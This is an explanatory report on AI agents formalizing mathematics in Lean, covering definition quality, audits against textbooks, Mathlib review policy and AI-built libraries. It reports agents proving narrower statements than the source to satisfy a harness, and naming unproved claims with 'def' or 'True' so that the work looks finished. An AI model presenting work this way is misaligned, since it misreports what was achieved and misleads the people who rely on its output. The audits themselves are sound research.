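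Hartshorne's proof uses induction on the dimension of the space. It first reduces the problem to irreducible spaces, which are not the union of two smaller closed subsets. In dimension zero, every sheaf on such a space is flasque, meaning that data on a smaller open region always extends to a larger one. Flasque sheaves have no higher cohomology. In higher dimensions, the proof passes to a closed subset of smaller dimension, where the theorem already holds, and builds a general sheaf from finitely generated pieces. Mathlib lacked much of the theory these steps need, so the agent had to decide what to define.

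One of the authors, an expert on Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the code as a contribution to a library. The proof had the right overall structure, and Ilin and Nugent call it remarkable and say no model could have produced it a year earlier. The definitions were much worse. The reviewer judged only one of the agent's 62 definitions well done.

That one, `TopCat.closedIncl`, is the inclusion map from a closed subset into the space that contains it. Mathlib already had the equivalent for open subsets, and the agent had probably copied its API. The name describes the map correctly, mathematicians have many uses for it, and the lemmas let people work with it without unfolding its definition.

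Some other definitions were too narrow. The agent needed finitely generated subsheaves, which are parts of a sheaf determined by a finite amount of data. It defined them only for sheaves of abelian groups on a topological space, but the same idea works for sheaves of rings and for sheaves on more general structures called sites. A human designer would define the general version first and derive the special cases from it. Anyone who needs the version for rings has to write a new definition, work out how it relates to the agent's, and adapt each theorem. Ilin and Nugent say this is often harder than starting again.

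Other definitions duplicated something in Mathlib. The agent's `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor` returns the data that a sheaf assigns to an open region, which Mathlib's `sheafSections` already does. The name mentions cohomology and filtered colimits because the agent was working on a proof about them, but the operation involves neither. The duplicate can also break later proofs. Lean attaches certain facts to a definition, such as the fact that an operation respects addition. Even after someone proves the two versions equal, replacing one with the other can cause a confusing error because Lean doesn't treat the attached facts as the same.

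A single keyword can make a definition harder to use. The agent gave a new name to a notion of height that Mathlib already had, but introduced it with `def` instead of `abbrev`, which would have let Lean unfold the name automatically. The agent therefore had to unfold the definition explicitly at each use before Mathlib's theorems about height would apply.

### What changed after the review

The authors turned the review into a checklist, and Claude and Codex worked through it for about two weeks. The same expert then reviewed the new version.

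The agents handled specific requests well. Several theorems about short exact sequences, a standard way of relating three sheaves, assumed that the sequence came from one particular construction. The theorems were true for any short exact sequence, and the agents removed the assumption. In other places, the original agent had set out to prove x = y but proved only "if x = 0 then y = 0", because that was all it needed. The agents now proved the full equalities, even where this meant changing a lot of other code. But the agents were also asked in the review to look for other theorems worth generalizing, and they made only a few artificial changes.

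Asking the agents for a cohomology API made the later files much cleaner, because their proofs no longer unfolded the definition. However, the agents added a lemma whenever a proof needed one, and the API file grew to almost 800 lines of mostly very specific results. They did better with an API for the dimension of a space, which is a much simpler notion. The agents' choice of definitions did not noticeably improve.

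Ilin and Nugent attribute this pattern to whether an agent can tell that it has finished. An agent can check that an old name is gone or that a theorem has one fewer assumption, but it can't check whether a definition will suit proofs that nobody has written yet. Ilin and Nugent also ran a loop that rewarded agents for shortening the code. This removed real redundancy, but short code can still rest on the wrong definitions.

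The figure of 1 in 62 reflects the reviewer's judgment of whether a library like Mathlib could use the definitions. The complaints are about narrowness, duplication and clutter rather than false mathematics. Some of the other 61 definitions only named something that the proof used once. The agent's task in the first stage was to prove a theorem, and nobody compared its definitions with a human's first draft of the same proof. The study covers one theorem, models from spring 2026 and the opinion of one expert, who was an author. Ilin and Nugent have published both reviews and the agents' logs, so other experts can check the verdicts.

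The same weakness was milder in the logic library of Feng and colleagues, where experts left most of the major definitions and core results unchanged, and in the ReuseBench tests of Pan and colleagues. In both, the agents were writing definitions for later statements to use. An agent seems to write better definitions for later use than when it is told only to prove a theorem, but still not good enough to use without review.

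### Checked statements that differ from the book

A definition can also fail in a more basic way, by not matching its source text. Meek and colleagues measured how often this happened in their project on numerical methods that compute approximate solutions to differential equations in small steps.

The agents, mostly running Claude Opus 4.6, fully proved 84 of the 175 statements in Butcher's textbook (48 per cent). They wrote Lean versions of 12 more but left gaps in the proofs. Coverage was over 74 per cent in four of the five chapters, but 34.8 per cent in the largest, on Runge–Kutta methods. Elsewhere, Meek and colleagues report that the project contains no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, perhaps because they counted a different version.

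During the run, the harness rejected any change that failed to compile or raised the total number of `sorry`s. Neither rule stops an agent from proving a narrower statement than the one in the book.

For the audit, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared 95 of the book's definitions and theorems with their Lean versions. It answered two questions about each one:

- Does the Lean version imply the book's version?
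- Does the book's version imply the Lean version?

If both answers are yes, the versions are equivalent. If only the first is yes, the Lean version is stronger, which is acceptable. If the first is no, the Lean version has lost part of the book's meaning and is divergent. The judge found 51 equivalent, four stronger and 40 (42 per cent) divergent.

A correct proof can still cover less than the book's theorem. The book states Theorem 550A for a certain type of matrix of any size n × n, but the agents proved it only for n = 1 to n = 7, as seven separate theorems, so someone who needs the result for n = 8 can't use them. In other theorems, the agents added assumptions that the book does not make, such as a bound on the size of a matrix. They also left out parts of definitions. Definition 312A introduces three kinds of weight used in analysing a method, but the Lean version contains only one,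 so anyone who wants to state a theorem about the other two must define them first.

Two authors regraded 20 of the judge's verdicts. They agreed with all ten approvals and with eight of the ten divergences. If the judge was right about 80 per cent of all the divergences, the true rate of divergence is about a third, not 42 per cent, but this estimate is very uncertain because the sample is so small.

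Both mistakes came from a Mathlib convention. In one case, the book calls a matrix stable if some constant bounds the size of all its powers. The Lean definition, `PowerBounded M a`, states that a particular number M is such a bound. A user gets the book's version by stating that `PowerBounded M a` holds for some M, but the judge treated M as an extra assumption.

The audit could also have missed errors, because the judge received the book's text and the header of each Lean declaration without the definitions that the header relies on. Given only the header of the theorem about `power` above, the judge could easily have mistaken it for the real theorem.

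Meek and colleagues applied the same method to two other projects. It flagged 18 per cent of 1,438 statements from Gloeckle and colleagues' combinatorics textbook. Those researchers counted only 340 targets, so this figure does not show how many of the targets are faulty. The method also flagged 25 per cent of 1,864 statements from M2F, a project on analysis. This is weaker evidence, because the judge compared the code with M2F's own description of it, rather than with the book, for all but 30 statements.

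Meek and colleagues suggest that the rate may be higher in numerical analysis because Mathlib covers the subject poorly, but Mathlib also lacked most of the material in the combinatorics book. Another possible reason is that Gloeckle and colleagues had agents compare each definition with the book during the run, whereas the evaluating agent in the numerical analysis project scored progress.

Meek and colleagues also checked whether proofs used the project's earlier results. In 33 cases, the book derives one result from another and the agents had formalized both. The Lean proof referred to the earlier result in only 16 of them. Gloeckle and colleagues' project had a similar rate, 45 per cent. Most of the missing references are harmless. In a sample of 30, 24 proofs had instead used a Mathlib lemma that served the same purpose.

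### Back-translation and test lemmas

Expert review is slow, so researchers have tried giving part of it to models. In back-translation, one model sees only the Lean code and describes it in ordinary language, and a second model compares this description with the original text. Because the first model hasn't seen the original text, it is less likely to read the intended meaning into faulty code.

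Meek and colleagues used back-translation as a second check on the same 95 items. It flagged 38, close to the 40 from direct reading, but the two methods agreed on only 72.6 per cent of the items. These figures imply that both methods flagged the same 26 items, direct reading alone flagged 14, and back-translation alone flagged 12. The team regraded only verdicts from direct reading, so they can't say which method was right when the two disagreed. Back-translation is useful for finding suspicious code, but with this much disagreement it can't certify a library.

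*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system that uses both methods on research papers. Theo checks each definition and theorem with two back-translations and two direct readings, divided between different models. It first removes the comments from the code, because an agent's remark about what the code is supposed to do could mislead the judge. When a check finds a discrepancy, another agent decides whether it is real, and one confirmed error is enough to reject the code.

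Theo also tests each new definition before building on it. One agent lists well-known facts that should be true of the new object, and another tries to prove them in Lean. An attempt to prove that 2³ = 8 would fail immediately with the faulty definition of a power, as would an attempt to prove that 2 is prime with the definition that allows no primes. Several agents write competing definitions, and Theo ranks the definitions by how many of these facts it could prove from them, how well the code matches the intended meaning, and how short the code is.

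A failed test can be hard to interpret, because the definition may be right and the proof merely difficult. When Feng and colleagues' agent left a condition out of a logical rule, it could not tell whether the definition was wrong or the proof was hard. A wrong definition can also pass a long list of tests, as a doubled Jacobian would in Buzzard's challenge.

Using mainly Claude Opus 4.8, Theo formalized main theorems from seven papers, and human experts confirmed that the statements were faithful. This shows that the process can produce faithful statements with people involved, but it doesn't give an error rate for the automatic checks, which would require counting the faulty definitions they let through.

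An exact match with the source isn't always desirable. One of the papers states a theorem for every whole number t > 0, but its formula divides by log t, which is zero when t = 1. Theo's version requires a larger t. Under Meek and colleagues' rules, an added condition counts as a divergence, but here it repairs the statement. Theo also found a counterexample to a lemma in the same paper's published proof, and an expert confirmed the gap.

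Garg is more optimistic about human checking, arguing that someone who reads Lean can check definitions and statements fairly quickly and leave the proofs to the computer. This works well for papers he wrote himself. Reviewing for a shared library takes longer, because the reviewer must also consider how others will use each definition. Ilin and Nugent's expert took a week to check about 5,000 lines of code. At that pace, the 130,000 lines from Gloeckle and colleagues' textbook would take about half a year.

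People also have to repeat some checks when the code changes. *GenLimitLib* (2026) presents a Lean library on the theory of language generation. To limit repeat checks, the library stores a fingerprint of each theorem statement and definition that a person has audited. When someone changes a statement or definition, the system marks only the affected audits for review.

### Definitions that only their makers have used

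The best reply to these criticisms is the Fermat run. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Buzzard points out that the agents built on one another's definitions, layer upon layer.

Heavy use exposes some bad definitions. If an agent had defined modular forms so strictly that none existed, theorems about all modular forms would have been easy to prove, but the definition would have failed when the argument had to produce a particular one. Anthropic reports that on the ninth day the agents also found that a statement was false as written, corrected it, and finished the whole branch of the proof within three hours.

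However, the agents' definitions had to suit only one proof, and the agents could work around an awkward definition by adding lemmas, as Ilin and Nugent's agents did for cohomology. People outside the project need definitions that are general, easy to find and compatible with Mathlib's.

Later users may have different needs if they are also agents. Ilin and Nugent accept that code full of narrow lemmas can be useful in a large repository that agents search, though not in a library that people maintain. Poor code may still hinder agents, however. Pan and colleagues cite a software experiment in which agents' success rates were up to 13.1 per cent lower when they built on agent-written code than on human-written code.

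A more recent audit, *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026), looks for signs of reusability across whole libraries. It compares four AI-generated libraries with Mathlib and two smaller libraries in which people review every contribution. It leaves out the Fermat project because analysing it would have taken too many resources. The table gives three of the audit's measures.

| Library | Written by | Private declarations | Instances | Text used once |
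|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 1.1% | 10.7% | 31% |
| CSLib | People | 4.1% | 6.2% | 36% |
| PhysLib | People | 3.4% | 5.4% | 43% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 17.2% | 2.7% | 37% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 14.0% | 3.2% | 42% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 18.7% | 0.8% | 51% |
| Atlas | AI | 37.1% | 1.2% | 61% |

Other files cannot use a private declaration. An instance records that an object has a known structure, for example that the integers form a ring, so that Lean can automatically apply general theorems about that structure. The last column gives the share of the code in declarations that the rest of the library uses exactly once.

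The AI-generated libraries have far more private declarations and fewer instances than the human-written ones, and both differences make them harder to build on. Making a minor helper lemma private can be good practice, but more than a third of all declarations in Atlas are private. Atlas and CSLib Frontier also have more code that is used only once than any of the human-written libraries, while FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti are within the human range.

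Agents also prove more intermediate facts inside long proofs, where no other proof can use them. The AI-generated libraries average 0.81 to 3.22 such facts per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-written ones. This may have more to do with a project's purpose than with who wrote it, since the Mathlib community's separate collection of one-off proofs, which is human-written, averages 0.89. But only 3.3 per cent of the declarations in that collection are private and 6.4 per cent are instances, much as in other human-written code, so purpose doesn't explain the differences on those two measures.

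The libraries also differ in age and subject, and people have been refactoring Mathlib for years. Asher and Pellegrino chose the measures they report from several dozen, and none of these measures can show whether a particular definition is right. They have not yet tested whether code scores closer to Mathlib on these measures after people rework it for inclusion there.

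## What happens when AI-written theory is offered to Mathlib

Anyone can propose a change to Mathlib, but its maintainers decide whether to accept it. So far the best-documented AI contributions they have accepted are lemmas, and the largest AI-written developments remain outside the library.

### How a contribution gets in

A contributor opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can read and comment on. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* describes the next stages. Once the code compiles without errors or `sorry`s, the request can join a public review queue. Anyone may review it, and the contributor usually revises the code along the way. Designated reviewers can recommend the request to the maintainers, one of whom must give final approval. A bot called bors then tests the change against the current library and merges it.

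Reviewers look for generality, good names, documentation, and a fit with the rest of the library. They prefer small pull requests, and contributors may label one "easy" to get it attention sooner. A pull request generally doesn't qualify for that label if it changes more than 25 lines or adds a definition.

A whole new theory also needs someone to update it as Lean and Mathlib change. The Lean community therefore asks whether a subject falls within the maintainers' own interests, and suggests a separate library on top of Mathlib if it doesn't. New foundational theory faces these hurdles whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

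The Mathlib community allows AI tools, but contributors must state which ones they used and how, and must understand and vouch for all the code they submit. The page setting out these rules also says that AI-written code was still far below Mathlib's standards in March 2026, and that closing the gap requires writing Lean by hand. It asks anyone unwilling to learn this not to open a pull request, because the request would take maintainers more effort than it saves them.

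AI systems can't ease the reviewers' workload either. Buzzard, a Mathlib maintainer, wrote in September 2026 that the library does not currently accept AI reviews, The Next Web reports. He added that people are reluctant to review AI-generated code because most of what is submitted is poor.

Meanwhile, the number of open Mathlib pull requests grew from just under 2,000 in September 2025 to about 3,000 a year later, when more than 600 were active in the review queue. It is unclear how much of this growth AI caused. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman attributes part of it to AI coding tools but could not find statistics that track it over time.

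### What AI systems have contributed

Some AI-written code has been good enough to merge. In January 2026 Chris Henson, replying to Tao (2026) in *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs*, noted that Mathlib and the computer science library CSLib had both credited Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, as a co-author of changes. Another project, MathlibLemma, uses language models to find and prove "folklore" lemmas, which mathematicians take for granted but Mathlib lacks. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *MathlibPR* that Mathlib has merged some of these lemmas. All three also worked on MathlibLemma, and they know of no other language-model project aimed specifically at extending Mathlib.

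These credits do not show how much AI-written code Mathlib contains, because a co-author credit does not separate the system's work from the person's, and a contributor who forgets to disclose a tool leaves no credit. MathlibLemma's contributions are lemmas, so they are not evidence that Mathlib has accepted foundational definitions designed by an AI system.

Even a single lemma can get a critical review. In February 2026 Buzzard commented on one that a contributor had adapted from Aristotle's output. It compared the sizes of two polynomials of different degrees, and its proof ran to about 30 lines. The contributor had shortened Aristotle's argument, but Buzzard thought they had not asked whether it was the right one. He wanted them to derive the lemma from a more general fact that also applies to functions that aren't polynomials: if f(x)/g(x) tends to zero as x goes to ±∞, then |f(x)| can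 exceed |g(x)| only on a bounded set. For example, |x| exceeds x² only when x is between −1 and 1.

A much larger offer the same month failed for more basic reasons. *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization* (Paris, 2026) listed parts of a 28,800-line project that might be useful to Mathlib. A swarm of agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written the code under Marcello Paris's direction. The mathematician David Loeffler found that many items on the list duplicated material already in Mathlib, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and Mellin transforms.

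He also found statements presented as results without any proof. One was the Jacobi theta transformation, which says that for every y > 0,

Σ exp(−πm²/y) = √y · Σ exp(−πn²y),

where both sums run over all integers. The agents had only given this statement a name, using `def`. Lean allows this for any statement, true or false, so it would accept `def Claim : Prop := 2 + 2 = 5` just as readily. Another definition, named after an identity for the Fejér kernel, contained nothing but the statement "True".

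Paris replied that the unproved statements were deliberate. They marked work for later agents, and the project also contained 981 proved theorems and lemmas. He had not meant to ask for a review, but Loeffler had already spent time on one, and the maintainers are concerned about losing time this way. Johan Commelin, speaking for himself rather than as a maintainer, said that such code is too easy to generate for people to feel obliged to read it. He argued that because AI systems produce code that looks polished, it should first prove useful in projects that build on Mathlib.

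### What became of the three large proofs

The Fermat code is public, but The Next Web concludes that none of it can currently enter Mathlib. Its size alone would be a problem. Tau Ceti, the AI-written library described earlier, allows up to 3,000 added lines in a pull request. Even at that limit, the 13 million lines of Fermat code would need more than 4,300 pull requests, well above the number now open at Mathlib. Removing repeated lemmas and boilerplate would reduce the total, but people would still have to decide which definitions to keep.

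Buzzard's project is therefore still adding number theory to Mathlib. His grant commits him to making pull requests for the subject's fundamental objects, and he described this work as ongoing in a passage quoted in the Hacker News discussion under jlebar (2026). A commenter there, fspeech, linked to a tutorial that explains the proof to human readers and takes its outline from the formal proof. The tutorial is an early use of the code by an outsider, though as a guide to the argument rather than as a library.

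In *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) suggested a way to bring such material into Mathlib. Agents would formalize the theory of the Tate curve from a textbook in a separate project. People might improve the main definitions, and then a person or an AI system would slowly submit the proofs to Mathlib. The Fermat agents have since built Tate curves for a different purpose, so someone could now try this with existing code.

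It is less clear how much of Gauss's code for sphere packing and the prime number theorem has entered Mathlib. Mathlib has a label for pull requests that bring in work from the sphere-packing project, as it does for Buzzard's Fermat project. The label shows that this work has a way into the library, but not how much of Gauss's code has been merged. Mathlib lists no such label for PNT+, the human project on primes whose files Gauss used.

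PNT+ itself accepts AI-written proofs. Kontorovich said in February that the project labels these contributions by the system that produced them and separately marks those that correct human mistakes in formal statements. Pietro Monticone, a contributor, records which statements Aristotle disproved and people then repaired. Here AI systems improve a library both by adding proofs and by finding errors in what people wrote. The project is also the kind of testing ground Commelin had in mind.

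### Whether models can judge a contribution

If AI systems could review reliably, people could spend their time on the difficult cases. Joseph Myers suggested in Buzzard's thread that AI systems take over the more mechanical parts of reviewing, and Morrison (2026), in *botbaki*, replied with a tool for this.

Xie and colleagues tested how well models judge a whole contribution. They collected 15,895 snapshots of pull requests from Mathlib's history, all of which compiled. A snapshot counted as ready if Mathlib accepted that version, and as unready if the contributor later revised it or the request closed without a merge. Models had to tell the two apart without seeing the reviewers' comments, and could answer "uncertain".

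The researchers first gave the models the changed code and a summary of Mathlib's guidelines, then added reports from automatic checks, and finally added the contributor's title and description. Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) could also read the rest of the library. To limit costs, the researchers had these two agents judge only 500 ready and 500 unready snapshots, while the other models judged the full set.

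The table gives the results with all the information. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it. "Uncertain" and unusable answers count as wrong.

| System | Ready snapshots identified | Unready snapshots identified | Balanced accuracy | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 92.0% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 99.9% |
| Claude Code | 38.0% | 12.0% | 25.0% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 2.3% | 36.0% | 92.9% |
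| Qwen3-8B | 48.3% | 0.0% | 24.1% | 97.0% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 0.0% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 11.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 1.7% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 13.5% |

Codex scored barely above the 50 per cent that a program would get by calling every snapshot ready. The figures imply that it approved about 415 of the 500 unready snapshots. It rejected only 83 snapshots in total, but about 60 of those rejections were correct. A reviewer like this could identify some requests that need more work, but its approval would be very weak evidence that a request was ready.

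Extra information did not help Codex, which scored 53.1 per cent when given only the code and guidelines. The lowest scores in the table are partly due to trouble with the format. Kimina and Goedel, models trained to prove theorems, often returned Lean code or prose instead of the required form, and Claude Code often ran out of time.

The researchers also paired an early version of each of 3,687 requests with the version that Mathlib accepted. Counting ties as half, DeepSeek scored the accepted version higher 51.1 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Differences in subject between contributions therefore don't fully explain its failure in the main test.

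These results are a poor guide to what today's best systems can do. Both agents used models older than those in AutoformBench, and the other four models are much smaller. Some unready snapshots may have needed only a minor change, or belonged to a contributor who lost interest. However, leaving out the requests that never merged hardly changed the scores. Xie and colleagues did not give Mathlib's experts the same task, so we can't tell what score a good human reviewer would get without seeing the discussion.

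### Libraries with other rules

Kim Morrison and Commelin drafted a proposal for a library called "merely true" in late 2025, but Morrison said in February that they had never launched it. Under the proposal, which thequantummilkman reproduces, the library would automatically merge anything that compiled without a `sorry` or an added axiom. No person would review contributions or vouch for the definitions, and contributors could rewrite or delete each other's work. The only protection against bad behaviour would be a rule that every account belong to an identifiable, reputable owner.

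The proposal's maintenance plan was to delete every file that stopped compiling when Lean changed, in the hope that agents would repair and restore it. thequantummilkman feared that large parts of the library would regularly disappear, and preferred replacing each broken proof with `sorry`.

Experience at Lean Pool, a library that AI agents maintain, supports this concern. Ilin (2026) reports in *Lean Pool* that one change of Lean version caused compiler errors in 44 of the library's 59 projects and a later one in 97 of 191, though two of the updates in between affected only 19 and three. Under the merely-true rule, each affected project would have lost at least one file, and any file that relied on a deleted one would have failed too. Lean Pool's agents instead repair the projects before the library adopts the new version.

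Lean Pool contains 211 completed projects with about 3.2 million lines of code. Its agents look for finished formalizations of known results and import them, and people can submit their own. AI systems wrote 102 of the projects, people wrote 70, and the rest are mixed. Ilin describes Lean Pool as a formal counterpart to an online archive of research papers, and he also co-wrote the audit that approved one AI-written definition in 62. He wrote one page of the Lean Pool paper himself and left almost all of the rest to AI, including most of the detailed statistics.

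Automatic style checks and reviews by language models take the place of Mathlib's human reviewers. The models look for duplicate definitions, unnecessary code, and statements that don't match their descriptions. Most of their reports approved the submission, but nobody independently measured how often they were right. Reviews also became expensive, with the median cost rising from about $0.20 under an earlier system to the equivalent of $89 under a newer one, which the project later redesigned and paused.

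Some evidence suggests that people or agents build on what Lean Pool stores. Its proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem, a result about sets of numbers with few distinct sums, uses an entropy library that was already in the archive. Ilin also cites an audit of solutions to LeanEval problems in which Lean Pool was the most reused outside repository. But the archive also holds human-written work, so this evidence doesn't show that anyone reused AI-written definitions.

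Tau Ceti is a more direct test because AI systems write all its code. Its organisers say AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first, but they expect trust to grow as later theorems use the definitions and connect them to other parts of mathematics. They are also developing tools to help people audit long chains of definitions. They follow Mathlib's design decisions but will not submit material to it. Mathlib contributors may adapt whatever they find useful, which leaves a person responsible for each contribution to Mathlib.

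Outsiders can also use Tau Ceti's code. The Lean Pool archive's project page, *lean-pool*, includes instructions for contributors to import Tau Ceti's modules directly instead of copying them. This connects the two libraries, but it doesn't show how many projects use Tau Ceti's AI-written definitions.

### The dispute over human review

Buzzard opened his February thread by asking what would go wrong if agents filled a copy of Mathlib with correct but badly written code. He could find no coherent argument against doing this, though he was not proposing it. In his view, Mathlib is both a place to find the right abstractions and a base on which AI systems can prove theorems. For the second purpose, he argued, the quality of a proof may not matter. AI systems can't attempt problems in the Langlands programme in Lean until someone has defined the objects involved. He guessed that fewer than 1,000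 definitions were missing for the big new theorems in all areas, and that careless methods could supply them in months instead of years.

Ilin also complains about the pace, blaming strict human review for Mathlib's linear growth. But review may not be the main obstacle for contributors. Michael Rothgang replied to Buzzard that reviewing had improved, and that the hard part was now turning nearly finished code into good pull requests. He said that in differential geometry, the hardest part is finding the right definitions.

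Myers worried that the inefficiencies of poor code would multiply. Suppose each proof is ten times longer than necessary and uses ten times too many intermediate lemmas, and each larger piece repeats the same material ten times. With n such levels, the library would be 10ⁿ times too long. The Fermat code's long compile time shows that this is a real problem, but the code also shows that agents with enough computing power can finish a very deep proof anyway.

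That proof partly answers another objection, from Rémy Degenne. He asked how well AI systems would prove theorems about carelessly defined objects, since their successes had relied on Mathlib's careful API. Six months later, the Fermat agents succeeded using their own definitions, although only for a single theorem.

Kontorovich relayed an argument from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy that mathematics is robust, because mathematicians often get a definition wrong at first and correct it when it causes trouble. An AI system that got the definition of a group wrong would also run into trouble and have to fix it. Shreyas Srinivas replied that mathematics may be robust, but formal code is brittle. The missing condition in Feng and colleagues' logic library gives some support to both views, since it did cause trouble later, but an expert had to find it.

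Duplicate definitions can each be correct, so the difficulty appears only when someone combines the projects that use them. Ruben Van de Velde pointed out that Mathlib is valuable because it has a single version of the real numbers and of a group. Putting AI-written code in one place would not guarantee a single version of each concept, but human reviewers can require projects to share a definition before either depends on its own.

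Buzzard agreed that people would have to check the important definitions, but thought this would take little time. Henson disagreed, because he already spends a lot of effort checking any definition that he knows AI helped to write. Much of the dispute depends on how much work this checking takes. If Buzzard is right, people could check the definitions and leave the proofs to machines. Otherwise, contributions would still be held up, waiting for people to check their definitions instead of their proofs.

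Xie and colleagues note that, besides finding mistakes, review helps contributors learn and helps the community reach agreement, so they want models to advise reviewers rather than replace them. Chris Birkbeck feared that an AI-written library could discourage people from doing the same work properly, since they might get no credit for something an AI system had already done. *AI and formalization* (Baez 2026) links to a discussion of the same concern about companies that formalize famous results in ways people can't easily understand.

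None of the alternatives yet tests whether a library can be built entirely without human review. Tau Ceti, Lean Pool and the Fermat proof all start from Mathlib, where people have already chosen the basic definitions and made them work together. Their success would show that AI systems can build on those definitions without the same review, but not that they could have developed the definitions that way.

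## Trials in which AI devises theory that no text contains

An AI system can settle a famous question without adding any foundational theory, because the concepts needed to state the question already exist. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, as Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) recounts. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that, for any ε > 0, the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Disproving this requires arbitrarily large arrangements of points that break the bound for one fixed ε. A proof would have had to cover every arrangement, but either result would answer the question using the concepts in which Erdős stated it.

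In the 1840s, Ernst Kummer introduced "ideal numbers" to restore unique factorization in some number systems that lack it. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this fails for numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole. For example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits any further. Kummer used ideal numbers to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes, and Richard Dedekind later turned them into ideals, which mathematicians now use throughout algebra. Nobody had posed a problem whose answer was "ideals", and only work that supplies a missing concept in this way creates new foundational theory.

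Kummer's example also shows that a concept can come out of work on a particular problem. AI systems' solutions to problems are therefore worth searching for new definitions, but the number of problems solved is a poor guide to how many new definitions the solutions contain.

### Early programs that proposed concepts

Douglas Lenat's program AM, the subject of his 1976 Stanford thesis, started with about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 hand-written rules of thumb, but no theorem to prove. AM used the rules to generate possible tasks and score how interesting each seemed, then worked on the one with the highest score. One rule was to look at extreme cases. Applying it to the divisors of a number led AM to numbers with very few divisors, including those with exactly two, which are the primes. AM later conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one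 way, but it had no means of proving this.

In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown published a critique of AM and its successor, EURISKO, called *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, a language built around mathematical functions. A small change to a short Lisp program often produces another meaningful function, so AM could find good concepts this way. As its concepts became more advanced and the programs longer, small changes mostly produced nonsense. Much of AM's apparent inventiveness therefore came from the language people had chosen for it.

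Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, built new concepts from old ones with a few general rules. Starting from the idea of a divisor, one rule counts the divisors of each number and another picks out the numbers with exactly two, which are the primes. HR also proposed numbers whose count of divisors is a divisor, such as 12, which has six divisors. Colton called these refactorable numbers and proved several facts about them, but two mathematicians had already published the same idea in 1990 under another name. HR ranked concepts by a weighted sum of measures, such as how simple the definition was, how many examples satisfied it, and how unusual its way of sorting examples was. A program can compute measures like these before anyone has found a use for the concept.

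*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) places these programs at the start of an ongoing line of work. A 2025 system called FERMAT, unrelated to the Fermat proof, generalizes HR and searches for a good measure of interest instead of relying on one that people wrote. It is rewarded for rediscovering concepts on a curated list, according to the blog post *Can AI Learn What Makes Math Interesting?*. A high score would show that a program can rediscover concepts that people value. But a valuable concept that nobody has thought of would earn no reward, because it would not be on the list.

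### Systems that propose theorems

Most recent systems propose statements rather than concepts. They too need a way to choose, since a computer can generate endless true statements. *Learning to Discover Interesting Mathematics* (2026), by Patel, Rammal and three colleagues, measures a theorem's interest by dividing the length of its proof by the length of its statement. This measure is meant to favor short statements with long proofs, from which people learn something they could not easily have seen for themselves.

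The ratio can mislead in both directions, as Gangloff points out. A routine calculation, such as finding the billionth digit of π, may have a one-line statement and an enormous, dull proof. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, though important, takes only a few lines. Patel and colleagues themselves note that the ratio does not capture the value of connecting distant fields. A definition also has no proof, so the ratio could score a new concept only through the theorems about it.

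Gangloff tested how well such measures match mathematicians' choices, using the notes at the top of Mathlib's files, where contributors list the main results. Given one listed and one unlisted theorem from the same field, the ratio ranked the listed one higher 68.5 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. A weighted combination of 15 features did so 78.3 per cent of the time. It gave higher scores to theorems whose proofs rest on a long chain of earlier results and draw on several fields. A language model given only the theorems' statements ranked the listed one higher 75.9 per cent of the time.

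Adding how often later proofs used each theorem did not improve these predictions. So as soon as a system has a proof of a theorem, it could make a fair guess at whether people will value the theorem.

An AI system would still have trouble choosing between versions of the same theorem. Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker forms and generalizations of 1,467 theorems, and kept the ones that another model could prove. Choosing by the features identified the mathematicians' version in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for random choice, and this small advantage did not carry over to types of variant absent from the training data. A good theory depends on such choices, because a result stated at the wrong level of generality may be no use for the next proof.

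In self-play systems, a statement's value depends on what a prover can learn from it. One model, the conjecturer, proposes theorems, and another tries to prove them and trains on its successes. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network, with links between those that have similar meanings. They show that if the network is well connected, the set of proved theorems grows exponentially even when the conjecturer moves through it at random. But this growth includes dull theorems as well as good ones, and they note that conjecturers in practice tend towards artificially complex statements that are not fundamental. They address this tendency by rewarding diversity.

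*CompassPlay* (2026) measures more directly what the prover gains. It compares the direction in which training on a new conjecture would shift the prover's parameters with the direction for the verified proof of the known theorem that inspired it. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is highest when they match. The paper tests the method by counting how many of 3,323 given theorems the prover eventually solves. The conjectures are exercises for reaching targets that people chose, and they don't need to be of interest afterwards.

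### Why a new concept is hard to reward

Lean's kernel can check a proof within seconds or minutes, and the result does not depend on anyone's taste. A training process can repeat this check millions of times. But the check does not measure whether a definition is mathematically valuable. The kernel would accept a definition of Kummer's ideals, and it would also accept a definition of the set of whole numbers whose English names contain the letter q.

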